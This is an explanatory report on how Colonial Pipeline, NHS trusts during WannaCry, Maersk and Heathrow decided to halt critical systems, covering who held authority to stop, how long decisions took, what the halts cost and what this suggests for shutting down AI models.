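# When organizations halt a critical system they depend on, and what this means for shutting down AI

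## What does it mean to halt a critical system?

Organizations sometimes switch off a computer system they cannot easily do without, usually because an intruder has broken into it or someone fears one has. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast, stopped all 5,500 miles of its pipeline after criminals encrypted its office computers. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry locked staff out of their computers at 34 of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run hospitals in England, while other trusts switched off working systems to keep it out. The following month the Danish shipping group Maersk lost some of its computer systems to another malicious program, NotPetya, and chose to shut down others.

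Companies that build AI models, and organizations that rely on them, face the same kind of choice with a much shorter history to learn from. Much of the evidence about how people behave when they have to stop something they need therefore comes from older cases. These cases need careful reading because people commonly use "shutdown" and "outage" for both decisions and accidents.

### Halts, and things that look like halts

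A halt is a deliberate decision to stop a working system or to cut it off from others. If the system breaks down by itself or an attacker disables it, that is a failure, because nobody in the organization decided to stop it. Maersk had a failure and a halt at the same time. In a presentation to investors, Maersk (2017) reported that the NotPetya malware had made applications and data unavailable and that the company had shut down several systems as a precaution. An early company statement, carried by the trade news site Seatrade Maritime, also described both. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, quoted a Hong Kong customer who knew only that the system had been down since the previous evening and that bookings were affected. Maersk put the cost of the whole event at 200 to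 300 million dollars, a figure that does not separate the malware damage from the cost of the halt.

Colonial's stop was a precautionary halt, meaning one ordered before anyone knows that the system is compromised or dangerous. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the company's chief executive told the House of Representatives that the attack had encrypted office systems, and that the company stopped the pipeline in case the malware spread to the computers controlling it. An even purer example came at the turn of the year 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date. The entire pipeline was down for a couple of hours, the only earlier time this had happened, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), the transcript of a June 2021 hearing.

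A planned phase-out also differs from a halt, because the organization sets a date and has time to arrange a replacement. The British government tried one with Windows XP, an old operating system that Microsoft was ceasing to support. In 2014 it told NHS trusts that they needed "robust plans" to move off the system by April 2015. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that about 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP on the day of the WannaCry ransomware attack. Someone who orders a halt doesn't have this time to prepare and must rely on whatever alternatives already exist.

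An organization can also restrict a system partially, by removing one connection or function and leaving the rest running. Some NHS trusts disconnected from N3, the broadband network that linked all NHS sites in England. Colonial has at times had a section of its pipeline out of service during a hurricane. For ransomware, official advice favours the narrower measure. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tells organizations to isolate the affected machines, or to take the network offline at the switch if several parts of it appear affected. They should power devices down only if they cannot disconnect them, because switching a machine off destroys evidence held in its memory.

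The difference between restricting a system and halting it is sometimes a matter of degree. A hospital that isolates an MRI scanner can still scan patients, but trusts told the National Audit Office that they could not then send the results to clinicians elsewhere in the hospital. Whether this counts as halting the scanner depends on whether its job is to make images or to get them to a doctor.

The 46 trusts that the audit lists as uninfected but disrupted include trusts that shut down or isolated their own devices, trusts that left N3, and trusts that lost access to patient records or test results because they shared systems with an infected neighbour that had shut down. The audit does not give a count for each, so it does not show how many of the 46 halted a system as a precaution. Its figure for diagnostic equipment, 1,220 infected devices or about 1% of the total, omits every device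 that staff unplugged to protect it.

### Malware, office computers and machinery

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts data so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Some ransomware needs a human intruder to move it through a network, and some spreads by itself. WannaCry exploited a weakness in Windows file sharing, which let it spread automatically in some cases. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and organizations with large Windows networks were among the worst hit. NotPetya could also spread by itself. Fortune (2017) described a demonstration in which it spread from one machine across the network within minutes, encrypting files, before the computers restarted and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin.

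Software like that keeps spreading while people work out what is happening, which is the basic argument for stopping first and investigating afterwards. A human intruder, however, can react to the shutdown. CISA warns that attackers may be watching for signs of discovery, and that if they see machines going offline one at a time, they may release the ransomware everywhere before the network goes down. It advises isolating systems in a coordinated way and arranging this by telephone.

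WannaCry also had a "kill switch", a term now common in discussions of AI. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a mechanism inside the malware that stopped it from locking more devices. The hospitals lost nothing when the attacker's program was stopped, but halting a system that a hospital needs is much harder.

The remaining technical distinction is between office IT and operational technology. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Industrial controls and building automation are examples. At Colonial, the finance software was office IT, and the computers that ran the pipeline were operational technology. The intruders encrypted office IT systems, but the company halted the operational technology, which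 nobody had seen misbehave. A month later, the forensic firm Mandiant had still found no evidence that the intruders had reached it.

The line between physical machines and office computers is less clear in hospitals. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP, an old office operating system, embedded in them, so they were open to the same malware as desktop computers. Hospital trusts could not apply updates themselves because the manufacturers managed the equipment.

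### A timeline for comparing cases

Five points are enough to compare one case with another. Colonial's record is among the most complete, but it still has a gap in the middle. The first date below comes from another witness's written testimony, as reported by the trade publication Utility Dive, and the rest come from Blount's testimony.

| Point | Meaning | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
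| First sign | The earliest trace of the problem, whether or not anyone noticed it | 29 April: an intruder logs in with an employee's username and password |
| Discovery | Someone in the organization learns of the problem | 7 May, just before 5:00 am: an employee finds a ransom note |
| Order | Someone decides on the halt and gives the instruction | 7 May, no clock time |
| Stop | The system is no longer running | 7 May, 6:10 am: staff confirm that every line is shut |
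| Restoration | Normal service returns | 12 May, evening: the lines begin returning to service |

Decision time runs from discovery of the problem to the order to halt the system, stopping time from the order to the stop, and outage from the stop to restoration. Decision time starts at discovery because nobody can decide about a problem they have not noticed. The eight days that intruders spent inside Colonial's network before the company discovered them therefore don't count toward its decision time, though they do reflect its ability to detect intruders.

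Blount said closing the pipeline took about fifteen minutes, counting from approximately 5:55, when employees began the shutdown. The order came earlier. He said the employee told a control-room supervisor "shortly after" learning of the attack, and that the supervisor issued the order, but not how soon. The decision could therefore have taken anywhere from a minute or two to nearly an hour, and stopping the pipeline anywhere from fifteen minutes to about seventy. Only the total is firm, at a little over seventy minutes. Blount's wording suggests an early order but does not confirm it. The split matters because a company that decides slowly needs clearer authority, while one that decides at once but takes an hour to act needs better controls or more rehearsal.

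Other records are even vaguer. Maersk told investors that it had acted "immediately". The National Audit Office reports that NHS England's emergency team first heard of the WannaCry attack at 1:06 pm and that NHS England declared a major incident at 4:00 pm, but it gives no time for any trust's decision to switch off its systems. Part of the reason is probably that a formal declaration is logged, while an order to stop may only be spoken across a control room. During WannaCry, many trusts had lost their email or turned it off, and staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones, which left poor records. The people who write public accounts also have their own purposes, and investors have little use for the exact time of an order. In some organizations, there may have been no single moment to record, only a growing agreement that the systems had to go off.

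Discovery and restoration times are less exact than the table suggests. Trusts began reporting problems in the late morning, well before the national team knew, so the decision time for the same attack depends on whether it is counted from the trusts' discovery or the national team's. The length of an outage depends on which service is measured, since services tend to return at different times. Maersk's port operator had all its terminals working again by the Sunday after the attack, when Maersk still described itself, in Fortune (2017), as on a journey to being "back fully online". Colonial's fuel outage lasted about five and a half days, but in the week of the Senate hearing, a month after the attack, the company was only just recovering seven of its finance systems.

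### Who orders, who acts and who pays

A critical system is one whose loss stops an organization, or people outside it, from doing something essential. Dependence is how much they lose, and how soon, when the system is down and they have only the existing fallback. A fallback is any other way of doing the system's work, such as paper records, manual control or a second supplier. How soon the losses come matters as much as how large they are. Maersk could take orders by hand the day after NotPetya struck, but an analyst at the Danish bank Sydbank told Reuters that the company could not keep this up "for many days".

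The loss often falls on people who had no part in the decision. At Colonial, a supervisor gave the order and other employees closed the lines. The people who then queued for petrol or found the pumps empty were customers of other companies, because Colonial owns neither the fuel nor the filling stations. Similarly, an NHS trust lost its patient records because a neighbouring trust had shut down a shared system. The trust that lost its records had not ordered the halt and perhaps could not have prevented it.

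Halt authority is the recognized right to order a halt without asking anyone else. Someone can have this right without being able to carry out the order, as when a chief executive may stop a pipeline but doesn't know which valves to close. A technician with access to the controls may have the ability but not the right. According to Blount, everyone at Colonial could stop work if they believed the safety of its systems was at risk, which is broad authority at a company that some 50 million people rely on for energy.

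AI models add another division, between the developer, which builds and runs the model, and the deployer, an organization that uses it in its own work. A developer can switch off a model that thousands of deployers need without knowing what each was using it for. Some deployers will have given work to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, often over many steps. A halt may leave such a task half done.

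### How far the evidence goes

Few cases are well documented, and those few are a skewed sample. People know about Colonial because petrol ran short, and about WannaCry because the NHS cancelled thousands of appointments. There is rarely an inquiry when a company switches off a system for ten minutes on a false alarm, or when it decides against a halt and suffers no harm. Without those cases, nobody can say how often a halt is the right choice or how long the decision typically takes. The famous cases can show what is possible, such as employees closing 5,500 miles of pipeline within 15 minutes of starting.

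Much of the testimony also comes from people whose own decisions were being examined. Blount told the House that stopping the pipeline was "absolutely the right decision" and that the response had kept the malware from spreading. The day before, he had told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs under oath that there was no confirmed evidence of intruders in the operational technology, and that DarkSide, the group responsible, does not typically go there. The halt may have contained the attack, but these facts fit equally well with an attack that was never going to reach the pipeline, so the good outcome is weak evidence that the halt caused it. The order may well have been sensible anyway, because the supervisor could not have known which was true, and the company did not know for days.

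Early statements call for particular caution. The day after the attack, a Maersk executive said that no data had been lost. By August, the company reported that "all recoverable applications" were running again, which suggests that some may not have been recoverable.

The National Audit Office's account of WannaCry is the most independent of the three because the office had no halt of its own to defend. Its counts still rely largely on what trusts reported about themselves. NHS England first listed 37 trusts as infected and later moved three of them to the disrupted group, but some trusts in that group also had a few infected devices. Computers at another 21 trusts had tried to contact the internet address built into WannaCry, and NHS England does not know whether those trusts were infected late or were running security checks.

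All three cases involve malware on conventional computers, where the organization knew what the system was for and suspected an outsider. With an AI model, the organization may suspect the model itself. Applying lessons from a pipeline or a hospital to AI therefore requires inference, which is stronger for human questions, such as who feels entitled to order a halt, than for technical ones.

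## Who gives the order to stop?

At Colonial Pipeline, a control-centre supervisor ordered the shutdown after an employee reported the ransom note. Blount, the chief executive, described that morning's events in his written statement to the Senate, and he mentioned no executive in that account.

### The missing 55 minutes

The shutdown began at about 5:55 am, about 55 minutes after the employee found the note, and the statement does not explain what happened in between. The employee may have needed time to work out what the note meant or to reach the supervisor. The supervisor may have hesitated or telephoned someone. Or the order may have come within minutes, and staff may have spent the rest of the time preparing to stop a line full of pressurized fuel.

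According to Fortune (2021), Blount had given the *Wall Street Journal* different times a few weeks earlier, saying that the company discovered the attack at around 5:30 and took about an hour to shut the pipeline. On that account, the pipeline stopped at 6:30 or later, at least twenty minutes after the time in his testimony. If the shutdown did begin at 5:55, the longest possible decision time would also fall to about 25 minutes. The sworn times are probably more accurate, since the company had had longer to check its records and "about an hour" may have been a loose description of the whole morning, but neither account includes the time of the order.

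Colonial could act much faster when the danger was familiar. When petrol leaked near Charlotte in 2020, an employee confirmed fuel on the ground at 18:42 and the control centre began shutting down two lines in the area at 18:43, according to a record held by the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality. The comparison is slightly generous to Colonial, because the minute is counted from when the employee confirmed the leak, not from when someone first suspected it, and because the two lines were only part of the system. Still, petrol on the ground is plainly a pipeline problem, whereas somebody had to realise that a ransom note on an office computer might affect the pipeline, which could explain part of the delay.

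There is also some doubt about who decided to shut the pipeline down. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the supervisor's decision to do so had been critical, but later in the same hearing he called it "my decision and the employees' decision". He may have been accepting responsibility for what his staff had done, someone may have consulted him before 5:55, or the supervisor may have stopped the pipeline and Blount may have decided to keep it stopped. The supervisor probably did give the order, since the written statement is more specific than Blount's passing remark, but it is unclear from the hearing whether anyone senior knew of it first.

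### Stop-work authority

In heavy industry, the power to halt work usually takes the form of stop-work authority, which lets any worker stop a job they believe is unsafe. Joseph Blount, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, gave the example of an extension cord that wasn't taped to the floor as the kind of threat his staff had trained to deal with. The same rule allowed a supervisor to close the company's pipeline, the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. Power-grid operators have a comparable authority to cut customers' supply.

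The supervisor didn't need an executive's approval because the company had given permission in advance. Its emergency process also had the same steps for every kind of threat: identify it, contain it, remediate it and restore service. Someone following that process after seeing a ransom note would already know that containment came next. The supervisor also worked alongside the people who could close the lines. The employee who found the note had the same right to stop work, but probably couldn't stop a pipeline from an office computer, and went to someone who could. All 950 employees had that right, but only a handful may have been able to use it to stop the whole pipeline.

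The rule also requires little evidence, since a worker need only believe that safety is at risk. Colonial did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread. Asked whether the halt had been a precaution, Blount told the Senate Committee that even a "one percent chance" of intruders in the pipeline's control systems justified shutting it down.

That is a strong claim. If a halt would prevent the harm intruders could do through the control systems, it is worthwhile when that harm, multiplied by the chance that they are there, is greater than the harm the halt causes. At one percent, the harm prevented has to be more than a hundred times the harm caused. This is easy to believe for a halt of an hour or two, because a ruptured fuel line can kill people, but harder to believe for an outage of five and a half days on a system that normally moves about 100 million gallons a day.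 Senator Josh Hawley said the outage left nearly 16,000 filling stations without fuel.

But the supervisor only had to decide whether to keep pumping while nobody knew what the intruders had reached, and could not have known that the outage would last five days. The company could decide separately how long to stay closed, with better information and more senior people. Letting lower-level staff stop a system is much easier to defend if someone else then decides when to restart it.

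### The ransom went to the top

Blount made the decision to pay the ransom himself, and it took him far longer than the supervisor's decision to halt the pipeline. The attackers demanded $4.8 million, or $9.6 million if the company delayed. Colonial decided to negotiate on the evening of 7 May, at least twelve hours after the employee found the ransom note. It paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, the next day. Before agreeing to negotiate, Blount consulted the forensic firm Mandiant and lawyers who had handled similar attacks. Outside experts also checked that DarkSide, the criminal group behind the attack, was not under US sanctions, because paying a sanctioned group can be illegal.

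The company had no rule that would have let someone below Blount decide whether to pay the ransom. It ran simulated cyberattacks, but he told the Senate Committee that its emergency plan did not discuss ransom. He called the payment the hardest decision of his 39 years in the energy industry.

It also made sense to treat a payment more cautiously than a halt. A company can reverse a halt, if slowly, but it usually cannot get a ransom back. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin, but Senator Rob Portman warned that other victims should not expect the same. Payment also encourages further attacks, which is why the FBI advises against it. But Blount did not know how much of his network the attackers had damaged, and would not know for days, so he wanted every available tool for restarting the pipeline. The decryption key worked only "to some degree", and the company later described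 its own backups as critical to the recovery, so it is unclear how much time the payment saved.

The two decisions also seem to have rested on different concerns. According to the written statement, the halt was meant to contain the attack. Blount talked about ambulances and other emergency services running short of fuel when asked how much worse things might have been without the payment. The testimony doesn't mention whether the supervisor thought about those people at 5:00 am. Stop-work authority is partly meant to work this way, because someone who has to weigh the East Coast's fuel supply before closing a valve will be slow to close it. But it could mean that nobody considers the harm to outsiders until after the halt. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy, Blount replied, "I would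 not say that we approached it that way."

### Containment or billing?

Soon after the attack, three people briefed on the matter gave CNN a less flattering explanation for the halt, in a report carried by the Texas television station KVIA. They said Colonial had stopped because its billing system was compromised and it feared it could not work out what customers owed. One person familiar with the response called that system central to the "unfettered operation" of the pipeline. Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn’t Bill Customers* (2021) recounted a similar claim made four days before CNN's report by the journalist Kim Zetter, who had reported that the attack compromised a "flow computer", which records information about fuel distribution. Colonial told CNN that it had taken systems offline "to contain the threat", a statement that did not directly address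 the billing claim.

Both accounts have weaknesses. CNN's sources were anonymous, and people briefed on a decision may not have taken part in it. Blount spoke under oath, but he had an obvious interest in giving the more public-spirited explanation. No senator asked him about billing, so the claim went untested at the hearing.

The details of the morning make containment the more likely reason for the order. A control-room supervisor who learns of a ransom note before dawn has an immediate reason to worry about the pipeline's controls and much less reason to think about invoices. Colonial also later ran the pipeline for almost a month while seven of its finance systems were still down, which counts against the strongest version of the billing explanation. This evidence is suggestive at best, because those seven systems may not have included billing.

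Billing more plausibly explains why the pipeline *stayed* shut. Colonial does not own the fuel it carries, so it has to track whose fuel went where. Blount said that the company spent the first week restoring the office systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. He did not name them, but they could well have included a system for measuring and charging for deliveries. If so, the supervisor stopped the pipeline to protect it, and the company then found that it could not easily run the pipeline without its office computers. CNN's sources and Blount may each have described part of what happened.

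### Running the pipeline by hand

While Colonial waited for its computers, staff kept the stopped line under pressure so that it would restart faster, and went out to read the gauges by eye. They also drove more than 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage, because the company could not at first rule out a physical attack as well. Within hours, Colonial was running some local lines manually with Mandiant's help.

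The company considered running the whole system manually too. Its operations team advised that repairing the office systems would be quicker, so the company did that. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021) summarized this as the company deciding that it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart with computerized controls. At the hearing, though, Blount compared manual operation only with repairing the systems, and he discussed the payment separately.

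Manual operation also depended partly on older employees' memory of how to do it. Blount told the Senate Committee that many of those who had once run the pipeline by hand were retiring or had already gone, and that the company was fortunate to have the "last bit of that generation". He did not say how many remained, or whether Colonial could have run the whole system manually with more of them. Unless the company trained replacements, it would be less prepared for a later attack.

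In May 2022 the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), issued Colonial a notice of probable violation and proposed penalties of nearly $1 million, mostly over control room management. It alleged that Colonial had not planned adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the disruption. Colonial answered publicly that it had restarted safely within five days and had run parts of the system manually before that. Such a notice opens a case but does not establish that Colonial broke the rules.

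The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected to PHMSA's approach in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, arguing that the penalty creates a "curious disincentive" for a company under a ransomware attack. An operator that expects a fine for a slow restart has a reason not to shut down. The firm also pointed out that the notice did not address whether Colonial should have kept pumping even if that let outsiders take control of the pipeline.

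However, PHMSA's complaint was about preparation, which a company can do long before any attack. An operator with a good manual plan would have little to fear from stopping. The objection is stronger for an operator that knows its plan is poor, because a halt would expose the weakness while continued pumping might hide it. A regulator could reduce that problem by routinely inspecting manual plans, so that it finds poor ones whether or not a company stops.

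### Heathrow closes while its chief executive sleeps

London's Heathrow Airport closed for most of 21 March 2025 after a fire at a nearby electrical substation late the night before. The fire caused a failure, the loss of power to parts of the airport, but closing the whole airport was a halt, and it disrupted roughly 1,300 flights. Heathrow then asked Ruth Kelly, a former transport secretary and a member of its board, to review the response.

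According to the Kelly Review (2025), the chief operating officer, Javier Echave, decided to close Heathrow while the chief executive, Thomas Woldbye, was asleep. The airport's alert system sent Woldbye alarms shortly after midnight, and Echave phoned him several times, but Woldbye's phone had gone into silent mode without his noticing. At about 6:45 am, Woldbye learned what had happened. The review concluded that Heathrow had made the right decisions on the day, and it recommended a second way of reaching key people in an emergency.

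Kelly's seat on the board is a reason to treat that verdict with some caution. The sequence of events is less open to dispute, because the review published it even though it was embarrassing for the chief executive.

Neither organization needed its chief executive to order the stop, but their arrangements differed. Echave was one of the most senior people at Heathrow and decided in Woldbye's place after failing to reach him. Colonial's supervisor was much more junior and, according to Blount's written account, did not need to call anyone. Heathrow's arrangement gives the decision to someone who can see more of the consequences, but it works only if the deputy is awake and knows that they may decide alone. Colonial's depends less on someone answering the phone. If Colonial's chief executive had been asleep, it would have mattered far more on the evening of 7 May, when the company had to decide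 whether to pay the ransom and had no rule to follow.

### What delegated authority needs

The person with the right to stop a system also needs a way to stop it, or to be able to quickly reach someone who has one. At Colonial, an employee had to talk to a supervisor, which may have taken up much of the missing 55 minutes. Training can shorten this step by teaching office staff which of their problems might also be pipeline problems. Senior people need to be reachable soon after the shutdown, because a supervisor who can close a pipeline on suspicion is not well placed to decide whether to pay a ransom or judge when the East Coast can no longer go without fuel.

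People must also believe that the company will support them if they turn out to be wrong. An employee who expects blame for a false alarm will ask permission first, even if the policy doesn't require it. Blount publicly defended his employees' decision, which should help the next supervisor, but in that case the attack was real. If the ransom note had been a hoax, the supervisor would have closed the pipeline unnecessarily, and how the company treated that person would have been a much better test of its policy.

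When so many people have this power, someone might use it needlessly. Colonial's history is slightly reassuring, because in some 57 years of operation the company had stopped the entire pipeline only once before, briefly, at the turn of the year 2000. But Blount did not say how long everyone had had stop-work authority, or how often staff had used it to stop a single line.

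## What happens when nobody knows who is in charge?

When WannaCry struck on Friday 12 May 2017, nobody in the English NHS could stop the entire system the way one supervisor could at Colonial. The service consisted of 236 trusts, which ran hospitals, ambulances and community care, and nearly 7,500 family doctors' (GP) practices. Each trust managed its own computers and could decide by itself to switch them off.

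Several national bodies sat above the trusts. The Department of Health had overall responsibility for cyber-security, NHS England coordinated emergency responses, NHS Improvement supervised the trusts, and NHS Digital gave technical advice. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack and passed none of them, but it had no power to make a trust fix anything.

The Department had a plan for a cyberattack that gave each national and local body a role, but it had not tested the plan locally. William Smart, chief information officer of NHS England and NHS Improvement, told MPs that this was "purely timing", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The NHS had planned tests, but WannaCry came first. NHS England therefore used its ordinary emergency procedures, which suit events like a train crash, where everyone can see what has happened and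 where. With WannaCry, officials took much longer to work out the cause and how many hospitals it had reached.

### An afternoon without instructions

The first trusts reported problems late in the morning. They had no clear guidance on whom to tell, so staff rang NHS England, NHS Digital or the police. According to Smart's (2018) *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack*, NHS Digital alerted the Department just after 1:00 pm to reports from four trusts. By 4:00 pm the number had risen to 16, and NHS England declared a major incident and held a national conference call. At 4:55 pm NHS Digital sent the whole NHS a bulletin describing the malware and how to deal with it. This is the earliest general advice on the attack in either official account, and it came nearly four hours after the national bodies first heard of the attack.

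The two accounts differ on when NHS England took charge. Smart wrote that it became the single point of coordination at 4:00 pm, while the National Audit Office found that the decision for it to lead came at 6:45 pm. Smart was reviewing his own organization, so the later time probably deserves more weight. Both could be right if NHS England began coordinating at 4:00 pm and the other bodies accepted its leadership only in the evening.

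Having several national bodies also made more work for the trusts. NHS England and NHS Digital often asked them for the same information, while hospital trusts tended to turn to NHS Improvement for information and support. NHS England wanted every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the relevant Windows update or, if infected, could still provide emergency care. NHS England's own IT team had no on-call rota, so staff came in voluntarily. A researcher who worked for none of these bodies activated the malware's kill switch that evening, before the NHS had finished identifying the trusts WannaCry had hit. NHS England closed the incident at 5:30 pm the following Friday.

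### Which trusts stopped, and why

The count of 34 infected trusts and 46 disrupted ones comes from the National Audit Office's revised report of April 2018. The first edition, from October 2017, counted 37 infected and 44 disrupted, and those figures still appear on a National Audit Office web page. Four trusts had disputed their classification. NHS England reclassified three as disrupted, and one other apparently dropped out altogether, since the total fell from 81 to 80. The revised figures are better because they include these corrections.

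The National Audit Office found that some of the 46 trusts had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because central advice had not arrived in time. Staff then had to keep records with pen and paper, and some trusts needed manual workarounds to give patients their medication.

Organizations outside the NHS made similar decisions. Some local councils cut their links to N3, the NHS broadband network, and some quarantined email from NHS addresses. No council reported an infection. But councils are responsible for the social care that many patients need when they leave hospital. The care regulator told the National Audit Office that some discharges could have been delayed because trusts could not communicate with social services.

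On Friday afternoon, managers in Yorkshire and the Humber contacted all staff in the region and told them to power down every device. WannaCry affected 5% of the region's GP practices, compared with 8% infected across England. This is weak evidence that the order helped, because Smart did not record when staff received it and the region's practices may have had better-protected computers. The order does show that managers could organize a halt across many sites that afternoon, at least where they had several ways of reaching people.

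### Turning off the email

WannaCry spread over the internet and N3, so a trust that left N3 closed one of its routes. NHS Digital found no case of it spreading through NHSmail, the national email system. But people first assumed that it was spreading through phishing emails, which is probably why so many trusts turned their email off. Trusts that turned off only their email gained little protection and lost their main way of communicating.

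NHS Digital also sent its security alerts by email, so trusts that had switched off their email as a precaution could miss the 4:55 pm bulletin explaining how to protect themselves. Two days later, some trusts still did not receive emails advising them not to pay the ransom.

When email had to go off, NHS Improvement telephoned trusts' chief executives, some trusts used social media, and staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. National bodies and trusts told the National Audit Office that WhatsApp had worked well. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that no alternative to email was available, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS must do more to prepare for another cyber-attack, MPs say*. The two views are compatible, since staff improvised with WhatsApp because the NHS had not arranged a backup, and an improvised network reaches only people whose numbers someone already has.

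Disconnecting a hospital from the internet also kept the researcher's kill switch from working there, which few people could have foreseen. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a particular internet address, and it stopped if it received an answer. The kill switch made that address answer, but a disconnected computer could not reach it, so any malware already inside the hospital could keep spreading.

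In *Cyber Collateral*, Wheeler and Alderdice reported interviews from early 2021 with people who had responded to the attack. One said that a hospital's administrators refused to reconnect to the internet, so the infection persisted inside and the hospital stayed offline. Daniel Card, a security researcher, described a central NHS instruction to unplug all internet connections. He said nobody could or would change it, even after he and others had explained the problem.

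Card's account is hard to reconcile with the National Audit Office's finding that trusts acted because they had no timely central direction. The instruction may have come later in the day, or Card may have meant a regional order like the one in Yorkshire. The interviews were also held nearly four years after the event, and most of the people quoted are anonymous.

Still, the difficulty they describe is believable. A trust could disconnect on suspicion, but reconnecting meant accepting the blame if the malware came back, so a hospital manager who did not understand the kill switch had good reason to wait. Colonial's chief executive could decide when to restart, but in the NHS it was unclear whose job it was to tell 236 trusts that they could safely go back online.

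### What the disruption cost

NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments between 12 and 18 May. That figure left out follow-up appointments, so NHS England used the normal ratio of follow-ups to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. Urgent referrals for possible cancer were cancelled for at least 139 patients. Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients.

Five trusts, in London, Essex, Hertfordshire, Hampshire and Cumbria, had to divert ambulances to other hospitals, and two more needed outside help to keep treating emergency patients. The malware had infected all seven, so the diversions were not caused by uninfected trusts shutting down their own systems. NHS England did not count the diverted patients or the cancelled GP appointments.

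The most careful measurement comes from *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019). The paper used national records of hospital activity from April to June 2017. It compared the change at infected trusts during the week from 12 May with the change at other trusts over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all hospitals equally. It also adjusted for the day of the week, bank holidays and lasting differences between hospitals.

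| Measure at infected trusts | Estimated effect in the week of the attack |
|---|---|
| All admissions | down about 6% |
| Emergency admissions | down 4% |
| Planned admissions | down 9% |
| Visits to accident and emergency | down 6% |
| Outpatient cancellations | up by about 13,500 in total |
| Deaths in accident and emergency | no significant difference |
| Value of lost activity | £5.9 million (95% confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million) |

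Ghafur and colleagues found no significant change in total activity across all trusts, possibly because other hospitals took patients the infected ones could not treat. They also warned that deaths are a crude measure of harm. A delayed cancer appointment would not show up as a death in an emergency department that week.

The study provides little evidence about the harm from precautionary halts. Its comparison group included trusts that had switched off their own systems. If those trusts also lost activity, the study understates the damage at infected ones, though patients diverted to neighbouring hospitals would have the opposite effect on the estimate. Ghafur and colleagues also compared the disrupted trusts with unaffected ones, but their main text doesn't report the result. Subtracting their 13,500 cancellations from NHS England's 19,494 would not isolate the effect of the halts either,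 because their figure estimates *extra* outpatient cancellations at infected trusts, whereas NHS England extrapolated from a count and included cancelled operations.

The government was slow to estimate the cost of the attack. In February 2018 Simon Stevens, NHS England's chief executive, told the Public Accounts Committee that trusts would "sigh a bit" if they received forms asking for their costs. Amyas Morse, who led the National Audit Office, called it "quite convenient" that producing a figure had proved impractical. That October the Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated the total at £92 million.

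About £19 million of that was lost patient care, on the assumption that the attack disrupted 1% of a week's care. The other £73 million was for IT support, nearly all of it in the weeks after the attack. The Department admitted it had too little data for a robust estimate, so about four-fifths of the total is based on rough assumptions about how much IT help trusts of different sizes needed. The £19 million is not directly comparable with the £5.9 million because it covers GP practices as well as hospitals. Neither estimate separates the damage done by malware from the cost of switching off healthy computers.

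### Sensible caution or avoidable disruption?

Early on Friday afternoon, an IT manager at an uninfected trust knew that something was spreading between hospitals, but didn't know how and had no official advice. WannaCry infected about one trust in seven before the kill switch stopped it that evening. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, which NHS England attributes partly to the malware reaching those regions earlier. Trusts elsewhere may have escaped only because the attack ended when it did. Shutting down needlessly would also have done much less harm than leaving computers on and getting infected, because a trust could turn healthy computers back on but had to rebuild or restore infected ones.

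There is evidence that widespread switching off was often unnecessary. In March, Microsoft had released a Windows update that would have protected most NHS computers. Rob Shaw, NHS Digital's deputy chief executive, told MPs that more than two-thirds of trusts had done some patching (installing such updates), so some of the trusts that halted were probably already safe. A further 135 trusts had no reported infection or disruption and showed no sign of contacting WannaCry's internet address, though some may have halted minor systems without reporting it.

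However, a trust might not have known that it was safe. Smart had previously worked at the Royal Free, a London trust with more than 10,000 computers and other devices, and told MPs that updating so many was far from simple. More than half of local NHS organizations told his review that they had failed to patch systems when required because they worried about how the downtime would affect patients. Some trusts had, in effect, avoided short planned stops and then faced a much longer unplanned one.

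Leaving N3 and isolating unpatched machines look like sound decisions, given what trusts knew. Switching off email without another way to communicate looks worse, though it was understandable while people believed email carried the malware. Staying offline after experts had explained the kill switch is the hardest decision to defend. The national bodies were partly responsible for that, since a hospital manager could not easily judge which expert to believe.

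Earlier central advice would have helped only if it had been right. A bulletin at 1:30 pm might have repeated the phishing theory and told every trust to switch off its email. Jake Williams, an American security expert, told Wheeler and Alderdice that the most damaging advice going around was to block the kill-switch address, which people had mistaken for the attackers' control centre. If a national body had passed that on, many more trusts might have followed it. When each trust decides for itself, responses are uneven, but one trust's mistake is less likely to spread to all of them.

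### What changed afterwards

After the confusion on 12 May over who was in charge, the NHS produced a "Cyber Handbook" under which the Department leads and NHS England coordinates in a major incident. Smart noted that the handbook does not cover local responses in any depth, although the original plan had not been tested locally. The national bodies rehearsed together in December 2017, and Smart recommended that they do so every year and that regional and local organizations run regular tests. NHS Digital also set up text-message alerts to trusts' chief executives and IT heads for when email is down, and began running its security helpline around the clock.

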